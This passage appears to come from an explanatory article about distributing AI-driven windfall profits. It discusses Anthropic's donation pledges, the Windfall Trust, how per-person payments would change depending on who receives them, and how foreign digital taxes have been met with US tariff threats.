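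Anthropic's founders have personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The company also matches its employees' donations of shares, which accounts for the $2 billion charge in its latest results. These donations could be worth far more than the clause would raise for years, but the donors choose the causes, and the public has no claim on the money.

#### Whose windfall?

The Windfall Trust set out to build a safety net for people everywhere who lose their work to AI. It began as a project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The trust has no windfall to share yet and has so far worked mostly on research and policy.

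The size of the payment depends heavily on who receives it. The $371 billion from the earlier example would pay each American about $1,090 a year, roughly what Sanders promises, or everyone on Earth about $45. For someone in New York, $45 hardly matters. But about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and if the money went only to them, each would receive about $460 a year, or $1.27 a day. Equal shares for everyone would lose most of this benefit to the poorest. Barnes accepted that loss within one rich country to win political support, but a worldwide fund doesn't need voters' support, so it has less reason to accept it.

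The moral case for including foreigners is that they contributed to the training data, buy the products and may lose their jobs too. In practice, though, no government represents them. Congress can tax American companies but naturally spends the money on Americans. A company can promise money to the whole world but can later withdraw the promise.

Other countries can tax AI companies on what they sell locally instead of waiting for a gift. In Wossnig's model, the 10% levy raises the same amount wherever the company puts its servers, although moving profits on paper to a low-tax country reduces the yield. The United States treats such taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Wossnig notes that Canada repealed its digital tax and India dropped its levy under this pressure.
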